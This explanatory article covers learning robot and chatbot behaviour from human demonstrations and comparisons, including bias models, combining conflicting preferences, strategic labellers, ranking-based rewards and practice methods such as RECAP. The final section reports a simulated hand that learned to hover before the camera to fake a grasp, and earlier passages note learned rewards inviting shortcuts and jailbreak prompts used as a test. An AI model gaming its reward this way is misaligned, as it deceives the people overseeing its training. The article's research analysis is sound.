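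A learner can also misjudge which options people had. If it wrongly assumes that a driver knew about a shortcut, it may infer that she dislikes it. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues showing that this error can be catastrophic.

### Learning the bias from data

Hand-built models include only the biases that engineers thought of. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner, meaning the way people turn goals into actions. A neural network can learn this from tasks with known rewards and then be used where the reward is unknown. Without known rewards, the network can start as a Boltzmann-rational planner and then adapt to the person's behaviour. That starting point is a normative assumption, since it steers the search away from the degenerate explanations. According to Hong and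 colleagues, Shah and colleagues concluded that learning general biases without prior knowledge is difficult.

Fitting β alone is cruder but needs far less data. Ghosal and colleagues report that it improves inference even when people have systematic biases that the Boltzmann model cannot represent. The improvement comes from giving biased choices less weight, so the learner still cannot infer what an unbiased person would have done. If drivers in a test with a known goal choose the worse of two options most of the time, the best-fitting non-negative β is 0. The learner then ignores their choices, which is safer than copying them but leaves it with no information.

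Most of this work assumes that a person's way of choosing is fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning, and points out that earlier models of suboptimal behaviour do not allow for this. Operators such as Allshire and colleagues' shirt-folders improve with practice, so an algorithm that assumes constant skill could mistake fumbling in their early demonstrations for a preference. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) relaxes the assumption in a different way, by allowing people to look further ahead in some situations than in others.

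Other recent work concerns what people notice and believe. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) builds on evidence that attention affects the simplified picture of a task that people use to plan. If an operator never looked at the second rod, her ignoring it is weak evidence of whether she wanted the nut there. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that actions alone only partly reveal an agent's goals and its beliefs about how the world works, and different beliefs can lead to different actions when conditions change.

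Engineers can test a learned bias model before relying on it by giving operators several known goals, fitting the model on the demonstrations for all but one, and checking whether it recovers the goal they left out. That goal should differ from the others in the same ways the real task will, for example by requiring more precision or more planning. A model fitted only to easy grasps could pass a test on another easy grasp and still infer the wrong goal when the same operator threads a needle.

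## When demonstrators want different things

Suppose a robot tidies a kitchen shared by two equal groups of people. It can put the utensils in a drawer (option A), leave them beside the stove (B) or stand them in a jar on a shelf (C). These options are worth 10, 0 and 6 to the drawer group, and 0, 10 and 6 to the stove group. If everyone demonstrates their favourite, half the recordings show A and half show B.

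A cloned policy that samples from these recordings picks A or B at random, which gives each group an average reward of 5. It never picks C, because nobody demonstrated it. A robot that knew both groups' rewards and maximised their average would choose C, which averages 6, compared with 5 for A or B. When people passed an obstacle on different sides, the robot could satisfy everyone by settling on one side, but if it settles on A here, half the people get nothing.

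Inverse reinforcement learning can identify C as the best compromise only if it infers the groups' rewards separately. Suppose people follow the Boltzmann model with β = 1, so they pick their favourite 98% of the time and C about 2%. A single reward function fitted to all the recordings would put C 3.3 below both A and B, ranking it last. Kim and colleagues also assume a common goal in defining their feasible set. If engineers declare both groups optimal, the set contains only rewards that make A and B equal and C no better than either.

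### Preference or lack of skill

Someone who leaves utensils beside the stove may want them there or may not have finished tidying. Methods that estimate expertise from agreement among demonstrators in effect treat the majority's choice as correct. If 85% of demonstrators always choose B and the other 15% always choose A, ILEED treats the minority as unskilled, even though they did exactly what they intended.

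The same formula, a shared goal plus a personal term, can describe a preference or an error. IRLEED models the personal term as a bias and leaves it out of the final policy. In *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020) model it as a strategy reward and keep it alongside the shared task reward, though they suggest it might also capture suboptimality. Whether the robot corrects or respects a person's departure from the shared goal therefore depends on whether the engineers treat that departure as an error or a preference.

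Consistent choices are partial evidence of what a demonstrator wants. Someone guessing among three options would pick A ten times in a row about once in 59,000 tries, so ten choices of A are unlikely to be carelessness. But false beliefs also produce consistent behaviour. A demonstrator may keep choosing A because she wrongly thinks the stove is still hot.

To tell preference from lack of skill, engineers can assign a goal, as in the test with the left-hand rod. Someone who merely prefers the drawer can still leave the utensils beside the stove when asked, unlike someone who lacks the skill. Engineers can also show demonstrators the finished kitchen and offer to change it. Both tests require access to the demonstrators, so they can't be used on an old dataset whose demonstrators are out of reach.

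### Inferring several goals

People's less-preferred choices contain useful information about their goals. With β = 0.18, members of the drawer group pick A about 60% of the time, C 30% and B 10%. In the stove group, the figures for A and B are reversed.

*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) gives every demonstration its own reward function and reliability. The method also infers how these vary across the whole population. One algorithm samples many possible population distributions, weights each by how well it predicts all the demonstrations, and uses the weights to average the inferred rewards. The method can therefore use what most demonstrators want to help interpret an ambiguous demonstration.

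This makes it harder to infer the goals of people in the minority. Suppose the method has inferred that 85% of people belong to the stove group. If Ana chooses A once, the odds that she belongs to the drawer group are 0.15 × 0.6 to 0.85 × 0.1, or a probability of 51%. If she chooses A again, the probability rises to 86%. Ben shares the majority's goal, and after he chooses B once, the probability that he belongs to the stove group is already 97%.

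Another approach sorts unlabelled demonstrations into clusters, each with its own reward function. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, did this with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between assigning demonstrations to goals and updating the goals. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, use a maximum-entropy version. It first calculates the probability that demonstration τᵢ came from goal k:

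hᵢₖ = mₖ P(τᵢ|ωₖ) / Σⱼ mⱼ P(τᵢ|ωⱼ)

Here mₖ is the estimated share of demonstrations with goal k, and ωₖ contains that goal's reward weights. The algorithm then sets mₖ to the average of hᵢₖ and moves ωₖ in the direction

Σᵢ hᵢₖ (Φ(τᵢ) − Eₖ[Φ(τ)])

This is the usual gap between demonstrated and expected feature counts, except that each demonstration is weighted by its probability of having that goal. In the kitchen, with equal shares, a recording of A has a 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) = 86% probability of coming from the drawer group. A recording of C has a 50% probability, so it does not help separate the groups. The goals need different starting values, because two identical goals would receive identical updates and never separate.

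Shah and colleagues tested their method on 20 shuffled trajectories through a small grid. Half came from a simulated walker that liked grass and half from one that liked rocks, and neither could enter water. The method learned separate preferences and correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also forbade several harmless squares that neither walker had visited. In the kitchen, a similar method could forbid C if everyone demonstrated only their favourite.

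Engineers often don't know how many different goals the demonstrators have. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, use a Dirichlet process mixture, so the number of clusters can grow with the data. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) combines a similar idea with a neural network. One part of the network computes features shared by all goals, and each new goal gets its own small reward model. Older clustering methods work less well outside simple settings. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) notes that the expectation-maximisation approach needs discrete states and few features, which is a serious limitation for medical or tutoring records with hundreds of continuous measurements.

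Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cluster the behaviour before inferring any rewards. A transformer turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, and training makes these lists similar for two slightly altered versions of the same trajectory and dissimilar for different trajectories. An algorithm then groups trajectories with similar lists, and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning runs on each group. In their experiments, this method clustered demonstrations and learned rewards better than the earlier Ess-InfoGAIL, and it did not need the number of groups in advance. Separating the steps also makes it easier to tell whether the clustering or the reward learning failed. However, people with the same goal can behave differently, and the researchers count distinct strategies as separate modes, so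 different clusters may not reflect different goals.

Chen and colleagues' method keeps the goals connected. For strategy i, it learns

Rᵢ(s,a) = R₀(s,a) + αᵢ R̃ᵢ(s,a)

where R₀ is the shared task reward, R̃ᵢ is the strategy reward and αᵢ sets its weight. A penalty on large strategy rewards encourages R₀ to absorb whatever the demonstrators have in common. On a simulated balancing task with 20 strategies, the inferred task reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true one, compared with 0.51 for AIRL, which fits one reward to all the demonstrations. For a hopping robot with two strategies, the correlations were 0.943 and 0.89. Ten people also taught a real robot arm three table-tennis strokes, and the trained robot hit 83% of the balls.

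The simulated demonstrators were trained on a task reward plus a reward for being different, the same form the method assumes. The method also needs a strategy label for each recording and assumes that everyone puts the shared task first. The people in the kitchen share no such task. With a squared penalty and equal numbers of recordings, R₀ would be the average, (5, 5, 6), which is nobody's goal.

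Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee (2020), in *Bayesian Experience Reuse for Learning from Multiple Demonstrators*, start from a target task and ask which demonstrators are relevant to it. They choose weights aᵢ that are non-negative, sum to 1 and minimise

‖ω_target − Σᵢ aᵢ ωᵢ‖² + Σᵢ aᵢ² uᵢ

where ωᵢ is the estimate of demonstrator i's reward weights and uᵢ is the uncertainty about it. If the target matches the drawer group's rewards and the uncertainty is small, nearly all the weight goes to that group. If the target is (5, 5, 6), each group gets half, but the selected recordings still show only A and B. The agent has to discover C in its own practice, which gradually replaces the demonstrations during training. The method also needs recordings with reward labels, and somebody has to decide what the target task is.

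### One policy for each person or one for everybody

If everyone has their own kitchen and robot, engineers can train a separate policy for each person, and everybody gets 10. But each policy then learns from only one person's recordings, even for skills that everyone needs, such as grasping a spoon. A policy conditioned on the user, π(a|s,u), can learn grasping from everyone's recordings and use u, the user's identity or inferred goal, to decide where the spoon goes.

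If the robot guesses a user's favourite correctly with probability p, choosing that option is worth 10p on average, which beats C only when p is above 60%. Before Ana has chosen anything, B has an expected value of 8.5 because 85% of people want it. After she chooses A once, A is worth 5.1 on average and B 4.9, so C is the best choice. After she chooses A again, A is worth 8.6. A conditioned policy therefore benefits from being able to choose a compromise or ask the user when it is unsure.

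The utensils in a shared kitchen can be in only one place at a time. Alternating between A and B would give each group an average reward of 5, which is still worse than C. Someone has to choose a rule for combining people's rewards.

### Rules for combining rewards

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a game in which a robot acts for N people, each with a private reward function. The robot observes their demonstrations and tries to maximise a social welfare function W(R₁, …, R_N). W could be the sum of everyone's rewards, or the reward of whoever is worst off. The table shows what the robot would choose in the kitchen under several rules.

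| Rule | Equal groups | Stove group's rewards tripled | Stove group is 85% of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a random person's favourite | A or B, evenly | A or B, evenly | B, 85% of the time |
| Most common favourite | A and B tie | A and B tie | B |
| Highest average reward | C | B | B |
| Highest reward for the worst-off group | C | C | C |

Maximizing the average reward across people counts gains of the same size equally, whoever receives them, and accounts for how much people care. Someone who did not know which group they would join and wanted the highest expected reward would choose this rule. But it requires rewards that are comparable between people, which inverse reinforcement learning does not provide.

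Suppose members of the stove group choose B 89% of the time and C 10%. Rewards of (0, 10, 6) with β = 0.54 and rewards of (0, 30, 18) with β = 0.18 fit these choices equally well. An algorithm that assumes β = 0.18 for everyone will infer the larger rewards. The averages become 5, 15 and 12, and the robot chooses B. The stove group's members may only be choosing more carefully, but the algorithm treats them as if they cared three times as much. C has the highest average only if the stove group's original rewards are multiplied by a factor between 2/3 and 1.5.

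One remedy is to rescale everyone's rewards to the same total. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues do this in part of their analysis, and Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf do it in one of their models. In the kitchen example, this makes C the winner again, but the result depends on which options are on the list. Suppose engineers add an option D, worth 0 to the drawer group and 10 to the stove group. The drawer group's rewards now total 16 and the stove group's 26. After rescaling, A scores 10/16 = 0.625 and C scores 6/16 + 6/26 = 0.606, so adding D makes A win instead of C, even though D itself loses.

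Engineers could also ask how much time or money people would give up to get the outcome they prefer. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) point out in a follow-up paper, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, that willingness to pay is hard to interpret when people are not equally wealthy.

Maximising the reward of the worst-off group protects minorities, so this rule chooses C even when the stove group has 85% of the people. However, its choice depends on where zero falls on each person's reward scale. Adding 10 to all of the drawer group's rewards would not change anyone's behaviour, but the lowest rewards would become 0 for A, 10 for B and 6 for C, so the rule would choose B. The rule can also let one person overrule everybody else. For example, it would choose an option worth 6 to everyone over one worth 10 to 99 people and 5 to one person.

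Copying a random person doesn't require comparing rewards, and it gives each group influence in proportion to its size, but it never selects a compromise that is nobody's favourite. Choosing the most common favourite is more predictable, but even a small majority gets its way every time.

A group can supply most of the recordings without containing most of the people. If every recording counts equally in the average, B overtakes C once the stove group supplies more than 60% of the recordings. To avoid this, engineers can infer each group's rewards separately and weight them by the number of people in the group. They still have to decide whose preferences count, because paid operators who record demonstrations may never use the robot, and the people who live with it may not have recorded any.

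### How pooled comparisons act as a vote

Developers often ask people to compare two results instead of demonstrating one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is widely used for chatbots, they fit a reward model to these comparisons and train a policy to maximise the predicted reward. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what happens when comparisons depend on information the reward model does not receive, such as who made them, which they call hidden context.

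They prove that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the standard method ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. In the evenly divided kitchen, all three options tie because every pair splits evenly. For example, the drawer group prefers A to C, and the stove group prefers C to A. The result would be the same if C were worth 1 or 9 to everyone. If the stove group made up 51% of the people, B would win, although C would have a higher average reward (6, compared with 5.1 for B).

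Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average rewards from anonymous comparisons. The pooled ranking matches that order when the hidden differences have the same distribution for every option. The kitchen example doesn't meet this condition because people disagree about A and B but agree about C. Noisy answers can help here, since people make fewer mistakes when the difference matters more to them. With β = 0.18, people would choose C over A 54% of the time, and C would rank first.

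They give the example of an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other information to advice about Pell Grants, which help low-income students, so the trained assistant mentions the grants less often. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but it greatly harms the low-income students.

The Borda count does not need a common scale, and it limits the influence of extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this limit disadvantages the low-income students but can also protect everyone else from a small group with dangerous demands. But as with rescaled rewards, the result depends on which options are listed. If engineers add a shelf for the jar that is slightly worse than C, C beats it in every comparison and wins outright in the evenly divided kitchen.

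To detect hidden differences, the researchers trained a model that gives each option a range of possible rewards instead of one number. They measured r², the share of the variation in rewards that the options themselves explain. In one chatbot dataset, raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. With one version of the model, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the combined data.

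They also tested whether this could make a chatbot safer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Another version of the new model, which scored each response near the bottom of its range, reduced this to 13.4%. This version was 66.2% accurate at judging helpfulness, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

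This check cannot detect every disagreement. In the evenly divided kitchen, noise-free comparisons split 50–50 for every pair, just as they would if nobody cared where the utensils went. Recording who made each comparison would reveal the two groups.

### Strategic demonstrations

If people know that a robot will combine their demonstrations, they may exaggerate. Suppose Ana, Cara and Ben want the jar 30, 40 and 50 centimetres from the stove. A robot that pools their demonstrations and uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning will match the average, which is 40 if they are honest. To get his preferred average φ*, Ben should demonstrate

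φ_Ben = Nφ* − Σ φ_others = 3 × 50 − 30 − 40 = 80

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues show that a computer can quickly find the best such demonstration even for tasks with many steps, so complexity alone does not prevent manipulation. Whether exaggeration helps depends on what the other demonstrators want. In the grid-world experiment by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, honesty worked best for a simulated person when the other demonstrator had similar preferences, but not when their preferences were quite different.

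Fickinger, Critch and colleagues compare this with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from conversations. Within a day, pranksters had trained it to make racist comments by sending it many extreme messages.

Allan Gibbard proved that a rule can give everyone a best demonstration that does not depend on what others do only if it restricts the outcome to two options, lets one person choose, or picks at random between rules of these kinds. Copying a random person's favourite qualifies, so a cloned policy that samples from the recordings gives people no reason to lie about a single choice like the one in the kitchen. Taking the most common action does give them a reason. If one other person demonstrates B and another demonstrates C, Ana's honest choice of A creates a three-way tie, worth 5.33 to her on average. If she demonstrates C instead, C wins, which is worth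 6 to her.

Lying becomes less attractive when people have to live with the results of their own demonstrations. If Ana's own tidying matters to her as much as the robot's later choice, honesty is worth 10 + 5.33 = 15.33 to her and lying is worth 6 + 6 = 12. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues calculate that, with three people and three options, having to live with the results reduces the share of possible preferences that can make lying worthwhile from 1/3 to 1/9. If the demonstrations matter enough, honesty is always best. This favours recording people at home over asking them to act out a task. Paid operators do not live with the results of their demonstrations, but they usually have little to gain from changing the robot's later behaviour.

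Even honest demonstrations may contain too little information. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues prove that if perfectly reliable people show only their favourites, the robot can keep choosing a worse option than the best compromise, however long it runs. In their method, people take turns choosing, but the robot carries out a person's choice only if that person has not chosen it before. After getting A once, Ana would have to reveal that she prefers C to B. With M options, the method guarantees that the best possible total reward is at most on the order of √(M log M) times what the robot achieves.

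Labellers can manipulate comparisons too. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single strategic labeller can make one existing method perform almost arbitrarily badly. In their example, the labeller pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. They also prove that, in the worst case, any method that gives none of its k labellers a reason to lie achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward. The kitchen is far from this worst case, since copying a random person achieves 5 out of 6.

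Kleine Buening and colleagues propose taking the median instead of the average. If Ben demonstrates 80 centimetres, the median of 30, 40 and 80 is still 40. Their method estimates each labeller's reward weights, takes the median for each feature and uses cautious estimates when data are scarce. Under certain conditions, the incentive to lie shrinks as each labeller makes more comparisons. One condition is that the policy can adjust every feature independently. The kitchen example doesn't meet this condition, because choosing A rules out B. The median also doesn't reflect how much the minority cares. If 51% of the people are in the stove group, the median rewards are (0, 10, 6), and the robot leaves the utensils beside the stove.

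## Doing better than the demonstrators

Once people have decided what a robot should do, they may want it to work faster or more reliably than they can by remote control. Copying sometimes achieves this. The chess models, for example, avoided many scattered blunders by playing the most common move. But copying cannot correct an error that most people share, and it rarely finds a better movement that nobody demonstrated. For that, the robot needs information beyond the recorded actions, such as a ranking of the demonstrations, a reward for each recorded step, or the results of its own attempts.

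### Learning a reward from rankings

It is often easier to say which of two attempts was better than to do the task well. T-REX, which Daniel Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns a reward function from such judgements. Someone ranks the demonstrations, and a network r gives each state a number. The modelled chance that attempt τⱼ is better than attempt τᵢ is

P(τⱼ ≻ τᵢ) = exp(Σ_(s∈τⱼ) r(s)) / [exp(Σ_(s∈τᵢ) r(s)) + exp(Σ_(s∈τⱼ) r(s))]

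Training minimises −Σ log P(τⱼ ≻ τᵢ) over all pairs in which τⱼ ranks higher. The probability P comes from the Boltzmann model with β = 1, applied to the person who ranks the attempts. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy, usually in a simulator, to maximise the learned reward.

Suppose three beginners leave the nut 30, 20 and 10 centimetres from the rod, and someone ranks the closest attempt first. A reward that rises as the nut approaches the rod fits this ranking, and it is highest at the rod, which no beginner reached. In the original tests on Atari games and simulated robots, T-REX policies often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration.

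D-REX, a follow-up by Brown and colleagues, produces the rankings automatically. It clones a policy, replaces a growing share of its actions with random ones, and assumes that noisier attempts are worse. The learned reward can then give higher scores to attempts that are better than the noise-free clone's.

The pairwise loss uses only the order of the attempts, but performance rarely falls evenly as noise increases. A little noise may hardly matter, somewhat more may ruin most attempts, and beyond that point everything fails anyway. SSRR, by Letian Chen and colleagues, corrects for this. It scores the noisy attempts with a first estimate of the reward and fits an S-shaped curve σ(η) to the scores, where η is the noise level. It then trains the final reward to minimise

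Σᵢ (Σ_((s,a)∈τᵢ) r(s,a) − σ(ηᵢ))²

In the original experiments, SSRR's reward had a correlation of about 0.95 with the true one, compared with about 0.75 for earlier methods.

Extrapolation fails when something other than quality explains the ranking. Robomimic's better operators finished the square-nut task an average of 172 steps sooner than the worse ones. A constant reward of −0.05 per step, which ignores the nut entirely, therefore puts the typical better attempt 8.6 points ahead and predicts the ranking with 99.98% confidence. A robot that maximised this reward would end each attempt as soon as possible, perhaps by knocking the nut off the table if that ended the attempt. In a game where good players survive longer, a constant positive reward can explain the ranking in the same way, and the agent learns to stay alive without scoring. Comparing clips of equal length removes this particular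 explanation, because a constant reward then gives both clips the same total.

Rankings made from noise also preserve shared errors. If every driver follows too closely, the noise-free clone does too, and D-REX ranks its attempts highest. Even a correct trend may not continue beyond the demonstrations. If people carry a full cup at 10, 20 and 30 centimetres a second and the faster attempts rank higher, the ranking doesn't show how fast the cup can move before it spills.

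### When the controls hold people back

Some demonstrators know exactly how to do a task but are limited by their controls. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies operators whose joystick moves a robot arm along only one axis at a time. They reach the goal slowly, through a series of movements, although the arm could move along all its axes at once. SSRR failed to learn a successful policy from constrained demonstrations like these.

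Li and colleagues' own method ignores the recorded actions and learns how close each state is to the goal. In a demonstration of T steps, the target for the state at step t is

f(sₜ) = δ^(T−t)

where δ is between 0 and 1, so the last state scores 1 and earlier ones score less. The reward for moving from s to s′ is f(s′) − f(s). With no discounting, these rewards add up to the same total for every route between the same two states. The discount factor is what favours a shortcut, because it makes progress worth more when it comes sooner.

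A shortcut may pass through states that no demonstrator visited. An earlier method pushed the scores of all the robot's own states towards zero, which discouraged the robot from exploring. Li and colleagues run the network several times with random parts switched off, and trust a score if the results vary no more than they do for the least certain demonstrated state. When the robot passes from one trusted state to another, the method interpolates the scores of the states in between. Suppose the robot takes four steps to get from a state 20 steps from the goal to one 8 steps from it. Each step of the shortcut then counts as three steps of the demonstrated route, so the states in between count as 17, 14 and 11 steps from the goal.

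A policy trained in simulation to pick up an object took 11 seconds on a real arm according to the conference abstract and 12 according to the full paper, while a cloned policy took 100. The reported speedup is rounded to ten times. In a simulated maze where demonstrators could use only a tenth of the robot's acceleration, the method succeeded every time, compared with 12% of the time for cloning.

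The method needs a task with a clear end, and it assumes that later moments in a recording are closer to the goal. This assumption is reasonable for a competent operator using an awkward joystick, but if a beginner keeps dropping the nut, each drop would count as progress. Qin and colleagues addressed the same problem by marking retries.

If the task already has a reward function, an agent can also work out when to stop following the demonstrator. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) gives an agent recordings of states without actions. The agent infers the missing actions from its own exploration and relies less on the recordings when it estimates that it can outperform the expert. It earned up to 130% more reward than DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses no demonstrations.

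### Joining the best parts of different recordings

Offline reinforcement learning uses rewards for the recorded steps to compare an action's value, Q(s,a), with V(s), the return to expect from that state. The difference is the action's advantage:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

One common approach is then weighted cloning with

w(s,a) = exp(k A(s,a))

where a larger k favours high-advantage actions more strongly. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RoMAN-Flow*, train robot arms this way. They set V above the average of the recorded values, so an action has to be clearly better than usual to get a weight above 1.

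Suppose Ana grasps the nut in 5 seconds and takes 15 to insert it, while Ben takes 15 seconds to grasp it and 5 to insert it. With a reward of −1 per second, both recordings have a return of −20, so a filter that keeps or drops whole recordings cannot improve on either. But both pass through a state where the gripper holds the nut above the rod, and the average remaining return from there is −10.

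At the start, Ana's grasp has a value of −5 − 10 = −15 and Ben's has −15 − 10 = −25. The average is −20, so their advantages are +5 and −5. For the insertion, the advantages are reversed. With k = 0.2, the weights are 2.72 and 0.37, and the policy uses the faster method 88% of the time at each stage. Its average time falls from 20 seconds to 12.4. As k grows, the time approaches 10 seconds, which neither person achieved.

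This works only if the two recordings share a state. If Ana holds the nut by its edge and Ben holds it by the middle, Ben's way of inserting it may fail from Ana's grip. A network that treats the two grips as the same state will then overestimate how well the combination works.

Weighting by advantage can also favour an action that most demonstrators avoid, which weighting by agreement cannot do. Suppose 40% of demonstrators take the right action and 60% take a shortcut whose advantage is 1 lower. With k = 2, the right action's share rises to 83%. This correction depends entirely on the reward, so if the reward did not penalise the shortcut, the shares would stay the same.

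A 2022 theoretical analysis by Aviral Kumar and colleagues favours offline reinforcement learning over cloning when the data are noisy enough to show the results of many different actions, especially in long tasks. Offline reinforcement learning can win even with expert data if only a few states are critical and most actions in the other states lead to success. Cloning trains the policy to match the demonstrator everywhere. In a task such as fitting a nut onto a rod, a value estimate can show that precision matters when the nut reaches the rod but hardly matters on the way there. Offline reinforcement learning offers less advantage if nearly every step is critical and the demonstrations are already good.

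Values estimated from real datasets are not always accurate enough to provide this advantage, as the poor results on robomimic's human demonstrations showed in 2021. Offline methods also learn only from actions in the dataset. If every demonstrator inserts the nut slowly, advantage weighting may pick the fastest recorded insertion, but the dataset contains no evidence about a faster one.

### How RECAP learns from practice

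A robot can find out what works by attempting the task. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe RECAP, a method that the robotics company Physical Intelligence uses to improve a vision-language-action model:

1. The model learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations covering many tasks and robots, then from demonstrations of the chosen task.
2. The robot attempts the task, and a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert takes over to correct mistakes, as in human-gated DAgger.
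3. A separate value model trains on all the recordings so far. It predicts the number of steps left before success, with a large penalty for failure.
4. The value model's predictions show whether each action brought success closer than expected. The policy trains on all the actions, with "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as an extra text input.
5. On the robot, engineers set this input to "positive". They can then collect more attempts and repeat the process.

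The advantage compares predictions a short time apart. Suppose the value model predicts that 60 seconds remain. If the robot works for 5 seconds and the prediction falls to 50, the robot has gained 5 seconds, so the advantage is +5. If the robot instead drops the nut during those 5 seconds and the prediction rises to 62, the advantage is −7. This comparison helps identify mistakes whose effects appear later. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that cannot fit a portafilter, the coffee holder with a handle, into an espresso machine because it grasped the handle at the wrong angle much earlier.

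Setting the input to "positive" changes the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

π(a | s, positive) ∝ π(a|s) P(positive | s,a)

Suppose most recorded actions in a state are the same shortcut. If the value model labels every right action positive and every shortcut negative, the conditioned policy always takes the right action. It also learns what bad actions look like from the shortcuts, which a filter would discard.

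RECAP labels every human correction positive, whatever the value model predicts. Amin and colleagues justify this by assuming that experts always make good corrections, though they acknowledge that even experts cannot guarantee consistent ones. The policy can therefore learn an operator's systematic errors as good actions.

### What practice achieved

The researchers measured throughput, the number of successful attempts per hour, because it depends on both speed and reliability. Practice more than doubled throughput for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate on both tasks. Success rates reached about 90% or more on every task except the varied laundry. In a demonstration of the system, the robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

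Most of these policies learned from corrections as well as from the robot's own attempts. Two experiments left out corrections, so they are better evidence of the effect of practice alone. In one, two rounds of 300 attempts each at folding T-shirts and shorts raised throughput by 50%. In the other, a shirt started in a position that often led the original policy to fold it with the collar facing down. Only folds with the collar facing up counted as successes, and after two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy succeeded 97% of the time.

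Performance on some tasks improves unevenly with more practice. Each round of box assembly practice had 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections. Throughput fell after the first round but reached twice its starting level after the second.

RECAP also produced much higher throughput than advantage-weighted cloning trained on the same laundry data. The weighted policy reached a reasonable success rate but worked more slowly, probably in part because weighting largely ignores low-advantage actions. The comparison comes from RECAP's own developers.

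### Faster practice and larger fleets

Retraining the whole model after each batch is slow. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, another method from Physical Intelligence, keep the large model fixed and train two small networks while the robot practises. One adjusts the large model's proposed actions ã, and the other estimates the value Q of the result. Training the first network minimises

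−Q(s,a) + c ‖a − ã‖²

where c controls how closely the robot must follow the original proposal. A person still labels successes, can correct mistakes, and decides when the small networks take over during training.

After 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data, the robot completed the hardest part of each task up to three times faster. Its success rate at driving in a small screw rose from 20% to 65%. In the critical phase of plugging in an Ethernet cable, half of its attempts were faster than every human demonstration. If the plug caught, the robot pressed and wiggled it, which no demonstrator had done. This is clearer evidence of going beyond the demonstrations than a higher success rate, because a policy can also succeed more often by copying people's best actions more consistently.

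Physical Intelligence has since tried to get similar performance from a more general model. In *π0.7* (April 2026), the company claimed that one model matched specialist models fine-tuned for individual tasks. If the claim holds up, a team may not need to train a separate policy for every task.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) first trains a policy on demonstrations and human corrections, then trains it further using only the attempts of up to 96 robots acting on their own and a success label for each attempt. The policy learns to copy the actions in successful attempts. After a failure, the method takes up to three seconds of observations from just before the attempt ended, finds similar moments in successful attempts, and trains more often on the robots' actions in those moments.

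Average success across five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3%, while six human teleoperators averaged about 81% on the same tasks. For packing a phone and its accessories into a box, using 96 robots raised success from 79.2% to 98.3%. Each policy was tested 120 times on robots that had supplied no training data.

A policy that copies only successful attempts can outperform the original policy because better actions make up a larger share of the successes than of all attempts. Suppose a robot uses two grasps equally often, and one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 60%. The better grasp then makes up 60% of the successful attempts. If each new policy copies the proportions in the previous policy's successes, the better grasp's share rises to 69% after two rounds and 88% after five.

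Results on real tasks are more mixed. With 16 robots on the packing task, copying randomly chosen successful attempts lowered the starting policy's success rate from 79.2% to 64.2%, while choosing moments related to recent failures raised it to 86.7%. Training with only eight robots also made the policy worse on two of the five tasks, possibly because their successful attempts covered too few of the situations in which the policy failed.

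The same experiments included RECAP and the small-network method. Both improved on the starting policies on average, but RECAP ended at 75.0% on the packing task. That comparison used a single round of RECAP, and Physical Intelligence's own box-assembly results got worse before they got better. *RePO-VLA* (2026) used an open-source reproduction of RECAP because no official code was available when it was submitted. These results do not yet show which method is best.

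### Exploiting a flawed reward

Optimising any measure tends to favour options whose scores are too high. Suppose ten actions are equally good, and each value estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 too high on average. A robot that always picks the action with the highest estimate therefore tends to pick actions whose value it has overestimated, especially where it has little data. BCQ's poor choices on robomimic fit this pattern.

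The label can also be wrong. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's comparisons of videos to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it. More practice would not have fixed this, because the people were rewarding the trick. A second camera or a force sensor could have exposed it.

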